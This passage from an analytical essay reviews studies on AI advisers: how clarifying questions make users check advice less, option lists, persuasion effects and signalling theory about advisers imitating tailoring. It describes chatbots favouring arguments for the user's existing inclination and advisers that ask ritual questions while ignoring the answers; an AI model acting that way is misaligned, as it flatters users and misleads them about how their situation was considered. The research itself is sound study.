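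Other contradictions are visible only to someone who knows the subject. A person who doesn't know about the fees for buying a home sees no conflict between "two years" and a recommendation to buy. Takayanagi and colleagues found another example in their interviews. An investor might ask for shares that don't rise and fall with the economy, and also for companies in the consumer discretionary sector. That sector sells things people can put off buying, so it does rise and fall with the economy. A participant who can't see the conflict between their own two requests is unlikely to notice when the adviser's recommendation satisfies one and violates the other.

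Omissions are even harder to notice. In several of the Australian cases, the adviser left out a topic, to the client's significant detriment. Kell's example was a client's debts. The clients knew they had debts, but may not have known that retirement advice makes little sense without considering them.

People appear to respond to bad reasoning when they see it. Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment by Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), who varied how well AI systems justified their moral advice and found that few people adopted badly justified advice. But most adults feel able to judge moral arguments, and a language model can usually produce a respectable justification for buying a home, whatever the user has said about moving.

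No study seems to have tested whether users notice when advice contradicts their answers, or how much more often they notice this than when it omits them. Researchers could truthfully tell people that an adviser will ask about their situation, then randomly vary whether its recommendation uses, omits or contradicts a key answer. They would need to choose questions where they know the right recommendation for each answer, and recruit people with a real decision to make. They would do better to count how many users object unprompted than to ask everyone afterwards whether they noticed, because asking would prompt people to go back and check.

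## Does being asked make users check the advice less?

Users can tell that an adviser ignored their answer only if they read the advice closely, and being asked a question may change how closely they read it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists follow-up questions among the human-like behaviors that influence how competent and trustworthy a chatbot seems. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested what people do when an assistant asks them questions and then gives them a plan with a mistake.

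### An experiment with planted mistakes

In the experiment, 180 people each worked through three of six everyday decisions, such as buying earbuds, choosing an apartment or planning a night in New York. A brief on the screen listed requirements that the plan had to meet. The assistant asked half the participants two questions about their preferences before making its recommendation, and gave the other half its recommendation straight away.

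Each decision had three parts, each with a fixed requirement and a preference that the brief left open. In one scenario, a smart lock had to be installed within a week, but participants could fit it themselves or pay someone to do it. The assistant asked about two of the three parts and always followed the answers. The software picked an option at random for the third part, and for all three parts in the group that got no questions.

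Everyone received one response that met all the requirements and two that each broke one of them. For example, someone who wanted to fit the lock themselves might get a plan for doing so with a bracket that takes two weeks to arrive. They could spot this without knowing anything about locks, by comparing the brief with a response of about 200 words. But in a pilot with 21 people, only six found a broken requirement, and only one found a factual error that they could have caught by checking the sources.

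Participants then either accepted the response unchanged or marked the paragraphs they wanted changed and wrote a request to the assistant. Those who had answered questions spent an average of 55.0 seconds reviewing each response, compared with 80.7 seconds for the others. They accepted a larger share of responses unchanged (60% against 46%), both correct ones (76% against 61%) and faulty ones (52% against 39%).

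The gap between correct and faulty responses was about the same in both groups, at 24 points with questions and 22 without. The questions seem to have made people readier to accept any response, without much changing how well they could tell good responses from bad ones. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a similar result for explanations, which on their own made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. Citing sources, which makes an answer easier to check, was linked to less reliance on incorrect ones.

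Carelessness explains at most part of the extra acceptance, because the plans also suited participants better after the questions. The share of responses that drew a request based on personal taste fell from 19% to 11%. A participant who rejected a faulty plan because they disliked the hotel would have counted as rejecting it, even if they had missed the mistake. On a stricter measure, participants named the planted mistake in their request for 38% of faulty responses without questions and 30% with them, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.14). The evidence that questions make people miss more mistakes is therefore weaker than the evidence that questions make them accept more plans.

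The shorter review time is also ambiguous. Participants who answered questions had already thought about two parts of the decision before the response arrived, and the review time didn't include that thinking. They may have read faster because the options were familiar, but familiarity doesn't explain why they also reported less need to double-check the plans (5.1 out of 7, against 5.7).

### Mistakes in the matters discussed

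The effect depended on where the mistake was. The table covers only the faulty responses. Its last two columns show those that came after questions, split by whether the assistant had asked about the part containing the mistake.

| | No questions | Questions | Mistake in a part it asked about | Mistake in the other part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% | 60% | 43% |
| Named the mistake in a request | 38% | 30% | 23% | 37% |
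| Later said they had noticed it | 50% | 40% | 37% | 43% |

Participants accepted a mistake more often, and named it less often, when the assistant had asked about that part of the decision (p = 0.019 for both). When the mistake was in the part it hadn't asked about, they did about as well as people who had answered no questions. So almost all the extra acceptance of faulty plans came from mistakes in the part they had discussed with the assistant. The third row shows no clear differences.

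At the end, Zheng and colleagues pointed out the mistakes and asked participants whether they had noticed them. People who said they had noticed a mistake had left the faulty paragraph unchanged 24% of the time, compared with 90% for those who said they had only suspected a problem and 92% for those who had noticed nothing. These are recollections, and some people may have claimed a suspicion only after hearing the explanation. If the recollections are accurate, users usually need more than a vague doubt to challenge an assistant.

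Participants who answered questions also felt the assistant understood their requirements and preferences better (5.4 out of 7, against 4.9) and were more satisfied with it (5.3 against 4.9). Their general trust in the assistant did not differ significantly from the other group's, so a company that surveys its users about trust could miss the change in how they treat the advice.

### Feeling understood or getting a better fit

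Zheng and colleagues offer two explanations. One is conversational grounding, which they take from Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan's *Grounding in Communication* (1991). People in conversation use questions, answers and acknowledgements to establish that they have understood each other well enough to carry on. When the assistant asks who should fit the lock, is told "I'll do it myself" and mentions this in its plan, the participant may feel that installation is settled. But they have agreed only on who will do it, and the assistant can still get the date wrong.

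The other explanation is preference fit. Users skim a paragraph that matches what they want because it looks well thought out, and they read one built on a random choice more closely because it is more likely to bother them.

The experiment can't separate these explanations because the assistant followed every answer it received, so its questions always came with a better fit. Both explanations predict less scrutiny of the parts the assistant asked about and more acceptance than in the group without questions. Zheng and colleagues suspect that both play a role, but think grounding better explains why people felt less need to double-check the response as a whole.

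Two more groups would help. One would answer ritual questions, meaning that their answers would be ignored and their plans built on random choices. The other would receive plans that fit their preferences without being asked about them at the time, perhaps because the researchers had collected those preferences a week earlier under another pretext. Ritual questions should reduce checking about as much as real ones if grounding causes the effect, but little or not at all if preference fit causes it.

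Existing studies give only hints. In Takayanagi and colleagues' experiment with shares, people felt equally well understood whether or not their interview reached the adviser, which favours grounding, but nobody measured how carefully they checked the advice. Akbulut and colleagues gave a chatbot some people's survey answers without those people knowing. This group comes close to the second missing group, and its members were less inclined to act on the chatbot's advice after the first day. Over the five days, changes in how competent and useful people found the chatbot also had more to do with repeated use than with personalisation. This suggests that a good fit doesn't by itself make people less critical, though relationship advice may work differently from shopping.

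The assistant followed every preference it asked about, so the study did not test whether people notice when their answers are ignored. For example, no participant said they wanted to fit the lock themselves and then received a quote for an installer. People might catch that kind of contradiction more easily than a late bracket, since they had stated their preference only a minute before. They might also miss it if answering the question had made them feel the matter was settled. Zheng and colleagues say their findings may not carry over to such errors.

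The participants also had nothing at stake, and two-thirds of the responses they saw were faulty, probably a far higher share than most people get when they ask a chatbot about earbuds.

### Do experts also find the answers better?

Clarifying questions have a good reputation partly because researchers often judge them by asking users. *Clarifying the Path to User Satisfaction* (Rahmani, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defines a useful clarifying question as one that leads to higher user satisfaction. By that definition, the questions in Zheng and colleagues' experiment were useful even to people who then accepted a plan with a mistake in it.

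*Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports four Google studies with a total of 163 people, who each brought their own health questions to a chatbot. In the first study, eight of ten participants preferred a chatbot that asked questions for at least four turns before answering. One said this made him more confident that the chatbot "wants to know more before jumping right into an answer".

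In the second study, the chatbot gave long responses along with its questions, and only one of ten participants answered the questions directly. Some hadn't noticed them, and one took them for rhetorical questions to think about on his own. A third study tried layouts that separate the questions from the rest of the response.

The fourth and largest study compared the resulting "Wayfinding AI" with an ordinary version of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each of 130 people used both, in random order. The Wayfinding AI asked a clarifying question in 88% of its first replies, compared with 8% for the ordinary version. Participants rated it as more helpful and better tailored to their situation, and its questions as more relevant. But they had no clear preference about which of the two they would use for a future topic.

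No expert assessed the answers in any of the four studies. The largest comparison changed both the layout and the questions, so it can't show how much each contributed. The Wayfinding AI's replies included a statement of how the user's latest answers had refined its advice (Schaekermann and Sayres, 2025, *Towards better health conversations*). That statement could make advice feel tailored whether or not it was true.

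A later Google study supplies some of the missing evidence. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to one of five chatbots that discussed their symptoms and listed possible diagnoses. One chatbot let the user lead the conversation, as ordinary chatbots do. Two asked the standard questions that medical students learn. The other two chose their own questions, and one of these was a variant of the Wayfinding AI.

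Breda and colleagues asked participants what a healthcare provider had diagnosed, and clinicians checked whether that diagnosis was among the chatbot's top five. All four chatbots that asked questions did significantly better than the one that let the user lead, and their average accuracy was 27.6% higher. The two that used standard questions found the diagnosis in 78% of cases, and the two that chose their own questions found it in 72%, a difference that could be due to chance.

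Experts have evidence, then, that asking improves the advice as well as how people feel about it. The improvement also suggests that the chatbots used the answers, since ignoring them would have added nothing, unless the extra instructions improved the chatbots' diagnoses in some other way. Lay people need the prompting. Breda and colleagues cite an experiment in which language models' accuracy fell from about 95% to 34.5% when lay people had to describe a medical case to them instead of the models reading it directly.

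The study is limited because only 1,228 participants reported a diagnosis, clinicians evaluated 517 of those cases, and some of the reported diagnoses may have been wrong. The clinicians ranked the chatbot's list above two lists by other clinicians in 53% of cases, according to *SymptomAI*, Google's summary of the study (Breda and Sunshine, 2026). This result doesn't show the value of asking questions, because the other clinicians worked from the chatbot's transcripts and couldn't ask their own.

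### Better advice and less checking

Questions can improve advice and also make people less likely to catch the mistakes that remain. What matters to the user is how many mistakes get through:

accepted mistakes = share of advice that is faulty × share of faulty advice that users accept.

In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, clarifying questions raised the share of faulty advice that users accepted from 39% to 52%. If the same happened elsewhere, asking questions would have to make faulty advice more than a quarter less common for users to accept fewer mistakes overall, because 39/52 = 0.75.

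Suppose that 20% of an adviser's recommendations are faulty when it asks nothing. Users then accept 7.8 faulty recommendations out of every 100 they receive. If asking questions halves the share of faulty advice, they accept 5.2, even though they check less. If the adviser asks but ignores the answers, the share stays at 20% and users accept 10.4, which leaves them worse off than if it had asked nothing. The 10.4 figure assumes that these ritual questions reduce checking as much as real ones do, which grounding predicts but preference fit does not.

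The accuracy gain in Breda and colleagues' study looks big enough to outweigh users' greater readiness to accept the advice. Chatbots that asked questions missed about a quarter of the diagnoses, and their 27.6% advantage implies that the other chatbot missed at least 40%. But people may not accept diagnoses at the same rates as recommendations for earbuds and apartments, and the study didn't measure how often people believed a wrong diagnosis.

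### When less checking is reasonable

Checking advice takes effort, and a good question can reduce how much checking is needed. Someone who has told the assistant that they want to fit the lock themselves has less reason to check whether it assumed otherwise. People can also be too suspicious. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) points out that rejecting correct advice can do as much harm as accepting incorrect advice, and that some users hesitate to accept predictions from models that are far more accurate than people. Participants who did not answer any questions asked for changes to 39% of the correct responses, though often as a matter of taste.

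Whether checking less is worthwhile depends on how common mistakes are and how much harm they do. After being asked questions, participants accepted 15 percentage points more of the correct responses and 13 points more of the faulty ones. If one response in ten were faulty, they would accept 13.5 more correct responses and 1.3 more faulty ones in every 100. Checking less would then be worthwhile if a missed mistake did less harm than about ten unnecessary requests for changes. In the experiment, two responses in three were faulty, and at that rate a missed mistake would have to do less harm than about 0.6 of an unnecessary request. These estimates hold only if every request to change a correct response is wasted effort and people would behave the same way when mistakes are rarer.

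Buying earbuds that the shop will take back may well pass this test, but buying a home almost certainly doesn't, because the fees if the buyer has to sell after two years far outweigh the effort of ten rounds of questions to a chatbot.

Participants also became less careful about details unrelated to the question they had answered. Saying who will fit the lock is a reason to stop checking that the plan names the right person, but it gives no assurance about the delivery date, which participants could check against the brief. If being asked about their plans makes home buyers skip that kind of comparison, they lose one of the few checks a novice can make.

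## What do option lists and "it is your decision" do to the reader?

In the rent-or-buy exchange, the chatbot also made a case for each option and told the user that the choice was theirs. Neither step requires knowing anything about the user, so an adviser could send everyone the same list and closing remark. Any harm this does depends largely on what is on the list.

### What a working list needs

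In an option list that works, each option is best for some plausible user, and the tradeoffs listed are those that decide between the options. The user's answers then remove options or reorder them. The table extends the invented numbers from the earlier rent-or-buy example.

| Option | Benefit to someone who stays long | Benefit to someone who leaves soon |
|---|---|---|
| Buy a house | 10 | −5 |
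| Buy a small flat that is easy to let | 6 | 0 |
| Rent | 2 | 2 |
| Buy the same house with a dearer mortgage | 8 | −7 |
| Live in a serviced apartment at hotel rates | −20 | −6 |

A good adviser might list the house, the flat and renting. Nobody who is sure of their plans should choose the flat, because the house suits long stayers better and renting suits short stayers better. The flat is for people who are unsure. If p is the chance of a long stay, the expected benefits are

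house: 10p − 5(1 − p) = 15p − 5

flat: 6p

renting: 2

Renting is best when p is below about 33%, the flat when p is between 33% and 56%, and the house when p is higher. The ranking is house, flat, renting for someone who answers "ten years", and the reverse for someone who answers "two years".

The tradeoffs on the list have to explain that reversal. Being free to paint the walls any colour is a real benefit of owning, but it seldom settles the matter. If the list mentions paint but leaves out the upfront fees, the user can't see why their length of stay matters.

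Suppose the chatbot lists the house, the same house with the more expensive mortgage, and the serviced apartment, then recommends the house, as it would for any user. Economists would call the other two options dominated, because the house is better than either of them for everyone, however long they stay. The chatbot can add that the decision is the user's without changing the outcome, since anyone who compares these three options will choose the house. Short stayers lose 5 points by choosing it, but would have gained 2 from ordinary renting, which wasn't on the list.

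A dominated option can do harm even on a list that includes renting. The more expensive mortgage is plainly worse than the standard one, but it still beats renting for someone who stays a long time. Marketing researchers call such an option a decoy because it can make the option that beats it look like a bargain without giving any reason to choose that option over its main alternative, which here is renting.

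Advisers sometimes have honest reasons to list a dominated option. The user may have seen an advertisement for the serviced apartment and need to hear why it is a bad deal. The more serious fault in the chatbot's list is the missing option, which a novice is unlikely to notice.

### Admitting the drawbacks

An adviser who mentions repair bills while recommending a house seems candid. Persuasion researchers call a message two-sided if it includes points against its own case, and they distinguish between mentioning an objection and answering it. For example, "Buying brings repair bills" only mentions an objection, while "Buying brings repair bills, but a survey will find most of the expensive faults first" also answers it.

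In a 1999 meta-analysis, the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe pooled experiments on messages that mention objections to their own position. He summarises the results in *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002). Across 42 studies, messages that answered objections were slightly more persuasive than messages that ignored them, with a correlation of 0.08. Across 65 studies, messages that mentioned objections without answering them were slightly less persuasive than messages that ignored them, with a correlation of −0.05. If half of all readers were persuaded overall, a correlation of 0.08 would mean that messages answering objections persuaded about 54% of their readers and messages ignoring them persuaded about 46%.

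The two effects almost cancel out. In *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) analysed all 107 studies and found an average correlation of −0.002. They estimated that the result of a new study of the same kind would probably fall between −0.277 and 0.273. So admitting drawbacks makes almost no difference on average but could noticeably help or hurt a particular message.

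The evidence that admitting drawbacks makes the speaker more credible is better than the evidence that it changes what people buy. Martin Eisend's 2006 meta-analysis of two-sided advertising is usually cited for the gain in credibility. O'Keefe and Hoeken left his meta-analysis out of their review because it counted several results from the same participants as if they were separate.

Advertisers usually admit to faults in unimportant features and praise the product on the ones that matter. Some of those faults even make the product more appealing. *When Small Means Comfortable* (2003) gives the example of a place with little space, which readers may take to be cosy. Its experiments supported the prediction that linking a drawback to a benefit in this way makes readers think better of the benefit, especially when they have time to consider the message. Similarly, "Buying ties up your savings"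 looks like a tradeoff but could help to sell a house to someone who worries about spending too much, because it suggests a sensible discipline.

Most of this research concerns persuaders whose aim was obvious. People may take a chatbot's list as neutral information, in which case there is less suspicion for an admitted drawback to reduce. They may also trust the recommendation after the list more because they didn't expect a sales pitch.

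A clear recommendation also seems to make advice slightly more persuasive. Across the 17 studies reviewed in *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct*, messages that stated their conclusion were somewhat more persuasive than messages that left readers to draw it, with a correlation of about 0.10. An adviser who only lists the options therefore probably gives up a little influence that an adviser who lists them, answers the objections and then says "buy" would keep.

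### "But you are free to refuse"

Telling people that they may refuse a request seems to make them more likely to agree to it. In a typical experiment, a researcher asks strangers for a favour and adds "but you are free to accept or refuse" for half of them. Christopher Carpenter pooled 42 such studies in 2013. According to *The One (Really Easy) Persuasion Technique Everyone Should Know*, the phrase led people to give more to good causes, agree more readily to surveys and give more towards a bus fare. "Do not feel obliged" worked just as well, and the effect was weaker for requests not made face to face.

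That summary reports that the phrase doubled the chances of a yes. O'Keefe and Hoeken reanalysed Carpenter's data, which cover 22,233 people, and found a correlation of 0.175. If half of the people agreed overall, about 59% would have agreed when the phrase was used and 41% when it wasn't, which doubles the odds of a yes but not the chances. The effect was still the seventh largest among the 30 message choices they compared.

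*Testing the reactance vs. the reciprocity of politeness explanations* (Carpenter and Pascual, 2016) compared two explanations for why the phrase might work. The first is that people resist requests that seem to threaten their freedom, and the phrase removes that threat. The second is that people repay politeness with politeness. In an online survey of 131 Americans, a request with the phrase seemed less of a threat to freedom than a plain or polite request. In a field study of 840 people in France, Norway and the United States, more people agreed to a request with the phrase than to a plain or polite one. Both results favour the first explanation.

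*The Effectiveness of the "But-you-are-free" technique*, a later review by Fillon, Souchet and colleagues (2023), casts doubt on the whole effect. They pooled 52 experiments and found a medium-sized standardised effect of 0.44. But they judged only seven studies to have a low risk of bias, and in those the effect was 0.11, with a plausible range from −0.18 to 0.40. These seven studies can't rule out a useful effect, since the top of that range is close to the overall average. More worryingly, the review estimated that only 6% of all the experiments run on the phrase, including unpublished ones, would be expected to give a significant result, when chance alone would produce about 5%.

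Even if the effect is real, it may not carry over to a chatbot that says "it is your decision". The strangers in these experiments were under some social pressure to help, and the phrase relieved it. A chatbot's user asked for the advice and can close the window at any time. The user also reads the phrase on a screen, where it seems to work less well. Finally, the experiments measured agreement to small favours, and people don't make large decisions, such as buying a house, out of politeness.

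People's opinions of an adviser can also change without affecting what they do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants made a decision about a donation after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person or getting no advice. They judged the chatbots more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, and also more sycophantic. The chatbots shared more facts and gave reasons for their recommendations more often. Yet donations did not differ between the three groups.

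### Order and balance in chatbots' lists

People tend to favour whatever comes first on a list. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites eye-tracking and click records that show this for search results. In its own comparison, people who chose independently favoured early positions more than AI agents did. This habit is sensible with a search engine, which puts the results it rates highest at the top, but a chatbot's list may not be ranked that way.

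The order of a list also affects what language models choose from it. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) varied the order of five hotels and found that models recommended a hotel 3.7 percentage points less often when it came last than when it came first. Position made little difference for most of the models, but for Gemini 2.0 Flash the advantage of coming first was about 26 points. In *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an AI shopping agent that compared pairs of products chose the first one in 56.3% of nearly 15,000 trials, and in about 65% when little else favoured either product. If the same bias affects advice, someone who asks "should I rent or buy?" could get a different recommendation from someone who asks "should I buy or rent?". Neither study tested this, and no study seems to have shuffled a chatbot's option list and measured what its readers chose.

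A list can look balanced because the model can argue well for almost any option. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) had models argue both sides of questions that people disagree on, and had other models score the arguments. The winning and losing sides' scores differed by only 1.13 points on average. The judges gave most arguments high scores, so they may have missed real differences in quality. Still, two equally polished paragraphs about renting and buying are poor evidence that the decision is close for a particular user.

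Other lists favour what the user already wants. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), 1,500 participants faced choices from 30 areas of economics and related fields. They first indicated which option they were inclined towards, and some then discussed the choice with a chatbot. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the participant's inclination than if it opposed it. A user who mentions being tired of renting might therefore get a longer list of reasons to buy, in even-handed language.

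### A respectful tone and an unchanged verdict

An adviser can defer to the user in tone by saying "it is your decision" without changing the advice. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, study this difference between tone and substance in moral advice. They call a reply receptive if it shows willingness to engage with the other person's view, such as by acknowledging it or looking for common ground, and substantively sycophantic if that view changes the verdict. For example, someone who dislikes a poem can tell its admirer "I can understand why you like the poem" and then explain that it has important flaws.

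Isley and colleagues used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They took replies that blamed the person asking, had language models rewrite them to be more receptive while keeping the verdict, and showed both versions to 200 people. Participants rated the receptive versions of human replies 1.50 points higher on a seven-point scale. The gain was only 0.13 points for model-written replies, probably because those were already fairly receptive. Participants also said they would rather take their own problems to the author of the receptive version. An adviser can therefore win approval through tone alone, at least when people state their preferences about replies to someone else's problem.

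Automated measures can also mistake a receptive tone for sycophancy. When Isley and colleagues made human replies more receptive, the replies scored much higher on existing measures of sycophancy, even though the verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of cases.

To measure deference in the verdict itself, they gave models each conflict twice, once in the words of the person asking and once as a neutral account in the third person. The score was

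deference = P(less blame in the user's own telling) + ½ · P(same blame in both).

A score of 0.5 means that, on average, the verdict doesn't favour the person telling the story. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 0.47 and 0.50, though they differed considerably in how receptive they were. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 5 to be more receptive, its score rose from 0.47 to 0.56, which means the verdicts that softened outnumbered those that hardened by 12 in every 100. When Claude instead wrote its reply first and then revised only the tone, it became much more receptive but its score hardly changed, at 0.48.

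This is good for moral verdicts, because the blame for a quarrel shouldn't depend on who describes it. Housing advice is different, because some of what the user says should change it. Their length of stay should affect the recommendation, but an obvious hope of hearing "buy" should not affect the estimate of what buying will cost. Writing the advice first and softening it afterwards works well if the adviser has already taken the length of stay into account. If it hasn't, the result is polite advice that ignores the user, and the reader can't tell from the politeness whether the length of stay was considered.

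### When an untailored list is good enough

A list can help people even if everyone gets the same one. In the original two-option example, a leaflet could explain that buying pays off only for people who stay long enough. If every reader applied this correctly, the leaflet could do as much good as an adviser who asks about length of stay and uses the answer. Its advice would have no answer-dependence, because the readers would do the tailoring. They would need to know roughly how many years count as long enough, so a useful list gives a figure rather than a decorative statement that buying "may suit longer stays".

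Lists also show people things they hadn't thought to want. Many of the shoppers Saracay and colleagues studied could state a preference only after seeing examples. A user who has never considered a small flat can't mention it when asked a question.

Even lopsided lists may do some good. The chatbot in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* favoured arguments for the participant's own side, but on average the conversations brought people with opposite inclinations closer together. This may be because people who have already made up their minds learn something from even a few points on the other side. That doesn't prove they chose better, though.

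Leaving the decision open is easiest to defend when it depends on values. Two people with the same savings and the same plans might reasonably disagree about whether to buy near their ageing parents or rent near a better job. An adviser who picks for them has to decide how much family should count against work, and knowing about mortgages doesn't qualify it to do that. It can, however, work out whether two years is long enough to recoup the fees on a house. If it lists the fees as one consideration among several and then says that the decision is the user's, a novice has to do that calculation alone, though it was the one part of the problem that needed an expert.

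## Are process markers easier to fake than good outcomes?

Users should give less weight to an adviser's questions, option lists and deference if many advisers who don't tailor their advice would make the effort to show them too. Economists and biologists study this problem as signalling, in which people infer a hidden quality, here tailoring, from behaviour that those without the quality can copy.

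### What makes a signal hard to imitate

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) described employers who cannot see how good a worker is but can see how long the worker spent in education. To isolate the logic, he assumed that education teaches nothing useful. As an invented example, suppose that employers pay an extra 10 points to anyone with enough education, and that each year of study takes 2 points of effort for a good worker and 4 for a weak one. If employers ask for three years, studying takes a good worker 6 points of effort and a weak worker 12, so only good workers study and employers can rely on the qualification. If employers ask for one year, both kinds of worker study, so employers cannot use the qualification to tell them apart.

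A signal separates good advisers from bad ones only if sending it leaves the good ones better off and the bad ones worse off. Asking how long someone plans to stay takes both kinds of adviser the same small effort, so if users trust advisers more for asking, both gain by it.

Michael Bacharach and Diego Gambetta applied this reasoning to trust in *Trust in Signs* (2001). Someone deciding whom to trust cannot see what makes a person trustworthy and has to go by signs of it, and must then decide whether to trust the signs. Przepiorka and Diekmann, in *Temporal Embeddedness and Signals of Trustworthiness*, give a formal version in which some people want a lasting relationship and others want to take the money and leave. A signal tells them apart if

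honest person's gain from being trusted > cost of the signal > cheat's gain from being trusted.

One example is a used-car dealer who offers a three-year guarantee. The guarantee costs more when the cars are bad, so a dealer with bad cars can't afford the repairs. Clarifying questions are different because an adviser who gives bad advice can ask them as easily as one who gives good advice.

Expensive signals are not always worth having. Przepiorka and Diekmann ran experiments in Britain, Russia and Switzerland and found that giving people the chance to pay for a signal did not raise overall trust, and in some conditions lowered it. They attributed this to the many participants who behaved honestly even though they could have gained by cheating.

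Signals that take little effort can also be honest. Cronk (2005), in *The application of animal signaling theory to human phenomena*, points out that when both sides want the same thing, a signal needs only as much effort as it takes to get the message across. A friend who knows about mortgages and asks "how long will you be there?" has no reason to pretend. These signals become less reliable when some advisers gain by looking attentive and the user can't tell which ones.

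### How much checking would keep imitators out

Users can discourage imitation by checking. Fearon (2013), in *Strategic dynamics of social mimicry*, models this as a game between people who might pass themselves off as something they are not and a target who can pay to investigate them. If imitation is rare, checking is a waste of effort. If it is common, checking pays, and imitation becomes less attractive. Where targets check some of the time, the share of imitators among those who show the signal settles at the point where checking just breaks even:

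share of imitators = cost of a check / (loss from missing an imitator × chance that a check exposes one).

In the rent-or-buy example, users lose an average of 2.8 points when an adviser ignores their answer. Suppose that a check takes effort worth 0.28 points and exposes half of the imitators. The share of imitators then settles at 0.28 / (2.8 × 0.5) = 20%. Doubling what imitators gain leaves the share at 20%, because users respond by checking more often. Doubling what users lose halves it to 10%. In this part of the model, the amount of imitation depends on how much users lose from it and how easily they can detect it, not on how much imitators gain.

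A novice's checks are probably much worse than that. If a check exposes one imitator in twenty, the break-even share of imitators is 0.28 / (2.8 × 0.05) = 200%. A share can't exceed 100%, so checking is never worthwhile for a novice. Fearon's model then predicts that everyone who gains more from imitating than they lose by it will imitate, and asking a question takes almost no effort.

The 20% figure also assumes that imitators lose something if they are caught. In one of Fearon's examples, a teenager tries to buy alcohol with a fake identity card. If checks are reliable and the penalty is nine times what the alcohol is worth to the teenager, a shop needs to check only about one young-looking customer in ten to deter this. A chatbot caught ignoring a user's answer may lose only that user's patience. If so, empty questions remain worthwhile even if users check every time, as long as they miss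 some.

Fearon adds that in most settings "a successful mimic leaves no trace". People who never find out who fooled them can't estimate how good they are at spotting imitators. He thinks they are likely to overestimate their ability and so check too little. For example, a home buyer who followed bad advice and sold at a loss two years later may blame the market and still believe they would notice if an adviser ignored them.

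### What a question is worth as evidence

Bayes' rule shows how far a question should change a user's mind. Suppose the user thinks there is a 30% chance that an adviser tailors its advice, and that tailoring advisers ask about the user's situation 90% of the time. If other advisers ask only 20% of the time, then after a question

P(tailors | asks) = (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.27 / 0.41 ≈ 66%.

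If the adviser doesn't ask, the probability falls to 0.03 / 0.59, or about 5%. The table shows the same calculation for advisers who imitate more.

| How often other advisers ask | Chance of tailoring after a question | Chance of tailoring after no question |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 66% | 5% |
| 50% | 44% | 8% |
| 85% | 31% | 22% |

Advisers that tailor their advice behave the same way in every row. Their questions become weaker evidence only because other advisers have started asking too. In the last row, a question raises the probability of tailoring from 30% to only 31%, while the absence of one still lowers it to 22%.

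These rates are invented, and the real ones depend heavily on how a company sets up its chatbot. Google's redesigned health chatbot asked clarifying questions far more often than the ordinary version of Gemini. A company could move its chatbot from the top row to the bottom one in the same way, without changing how the chatbot uses the answers.

A clarifying question can even be evidence against tailoring. An adviser who asks only when the answer could change the advice will often ask nothing when a user has already explained everything. If, for such users, advisers who tailor their advice ask 60% of the time and the others ask 85% of the time out of routine, a question lowers the probability of tailoring from 30% to 23%, and not asking raises it to 53%.

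There is some evidence that trustworthy people skip a signal they don't need. In *Signs and (counter)signals of trustworthiness*, Gambetta and Székely (2014) had people share money with someone else. Participants learned only afterwards that a future partner would be told roughly how generous they had been before deciding whether to trust them. They could then share money a second time, and the partner would see this. Those who had been clearly generous or clearly mean mostly didn't. The people in between were the most likely to share again, many of them to avoid being mistaken for the mean ones.

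How well a process marker works also depends on who is judging the advice. *Signaling to Experts* (Kurlat and Scheuer, 2020) models a market in which firms differ in how well they can judge workers directly, and some good workers forgo the signal because better-informed firms hire them without it. An adviser whose clients are mostly experts might likewise skip asking questions for show, and a novice who came across that adviser would wrongly mark it down.

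### When tailored writing became cheap

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) measured something similar to the fall from 66% to 31%, but in job applications. It studied 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs on Freelancer.com from 2021 to mid-2024. People on the site bid for small jobs, such as building a website, and send a short written proposal with each bid.

They had a language model score proposals on nine questions. Five were about the particular job, such as whether the applicant had read the details and understood the goal, and four were about general qualities such as clear English and relevant experience. The job-specific questions counted double, but a proposal got no credit for them if it was nearly identical to another by the same person. Scores could range from 0 to 18. The table compares scores from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 with scores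 for jobs posted from late March 2024.

| | Before ChatGPT | From March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Price cut that would raise the chance of being hired as much as a score one standard deviation higher | $26 | $15 |
| Rise in the chance of a five-star job for a score one standard deviation higher | About 5 percentage points | About 0 |

The first two rows cover applicants in general, and the last covers only those who got the job. The last row is Galdin and Silbert's estimates multiplied by the spread of scores in each period.

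Before ChatGPT, applicants who spent longer on a proposal wrote a more tailored one and were more likely to finish the job with five stars. The proposal was a sign of effort, though the effort was small, since people took an average of about a minute and a half to read the post and respond. But each application had a small chance of success, so even 90 seconds was apparently enough to put some people off.

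In April 2023 the site introduced a tool that writes a proposal with one click. Proposals written with it scored 11.9 on average, more than twice the old norm, and the ones that took longer to write scored slightly lower. The time an applicant spent still predicted a good result almost as well as before, but employers can't see that time, and they could no longer judge it well from the text.

The proposals' scores became more spread out. Employers could still tell a tailored proposal from a generic one, but the difference no longer predicted who would do the job well. They continued to treat tailoring as worth $15, perhaps because they were slow to adjust or because it still reflected something that star ratings miss.

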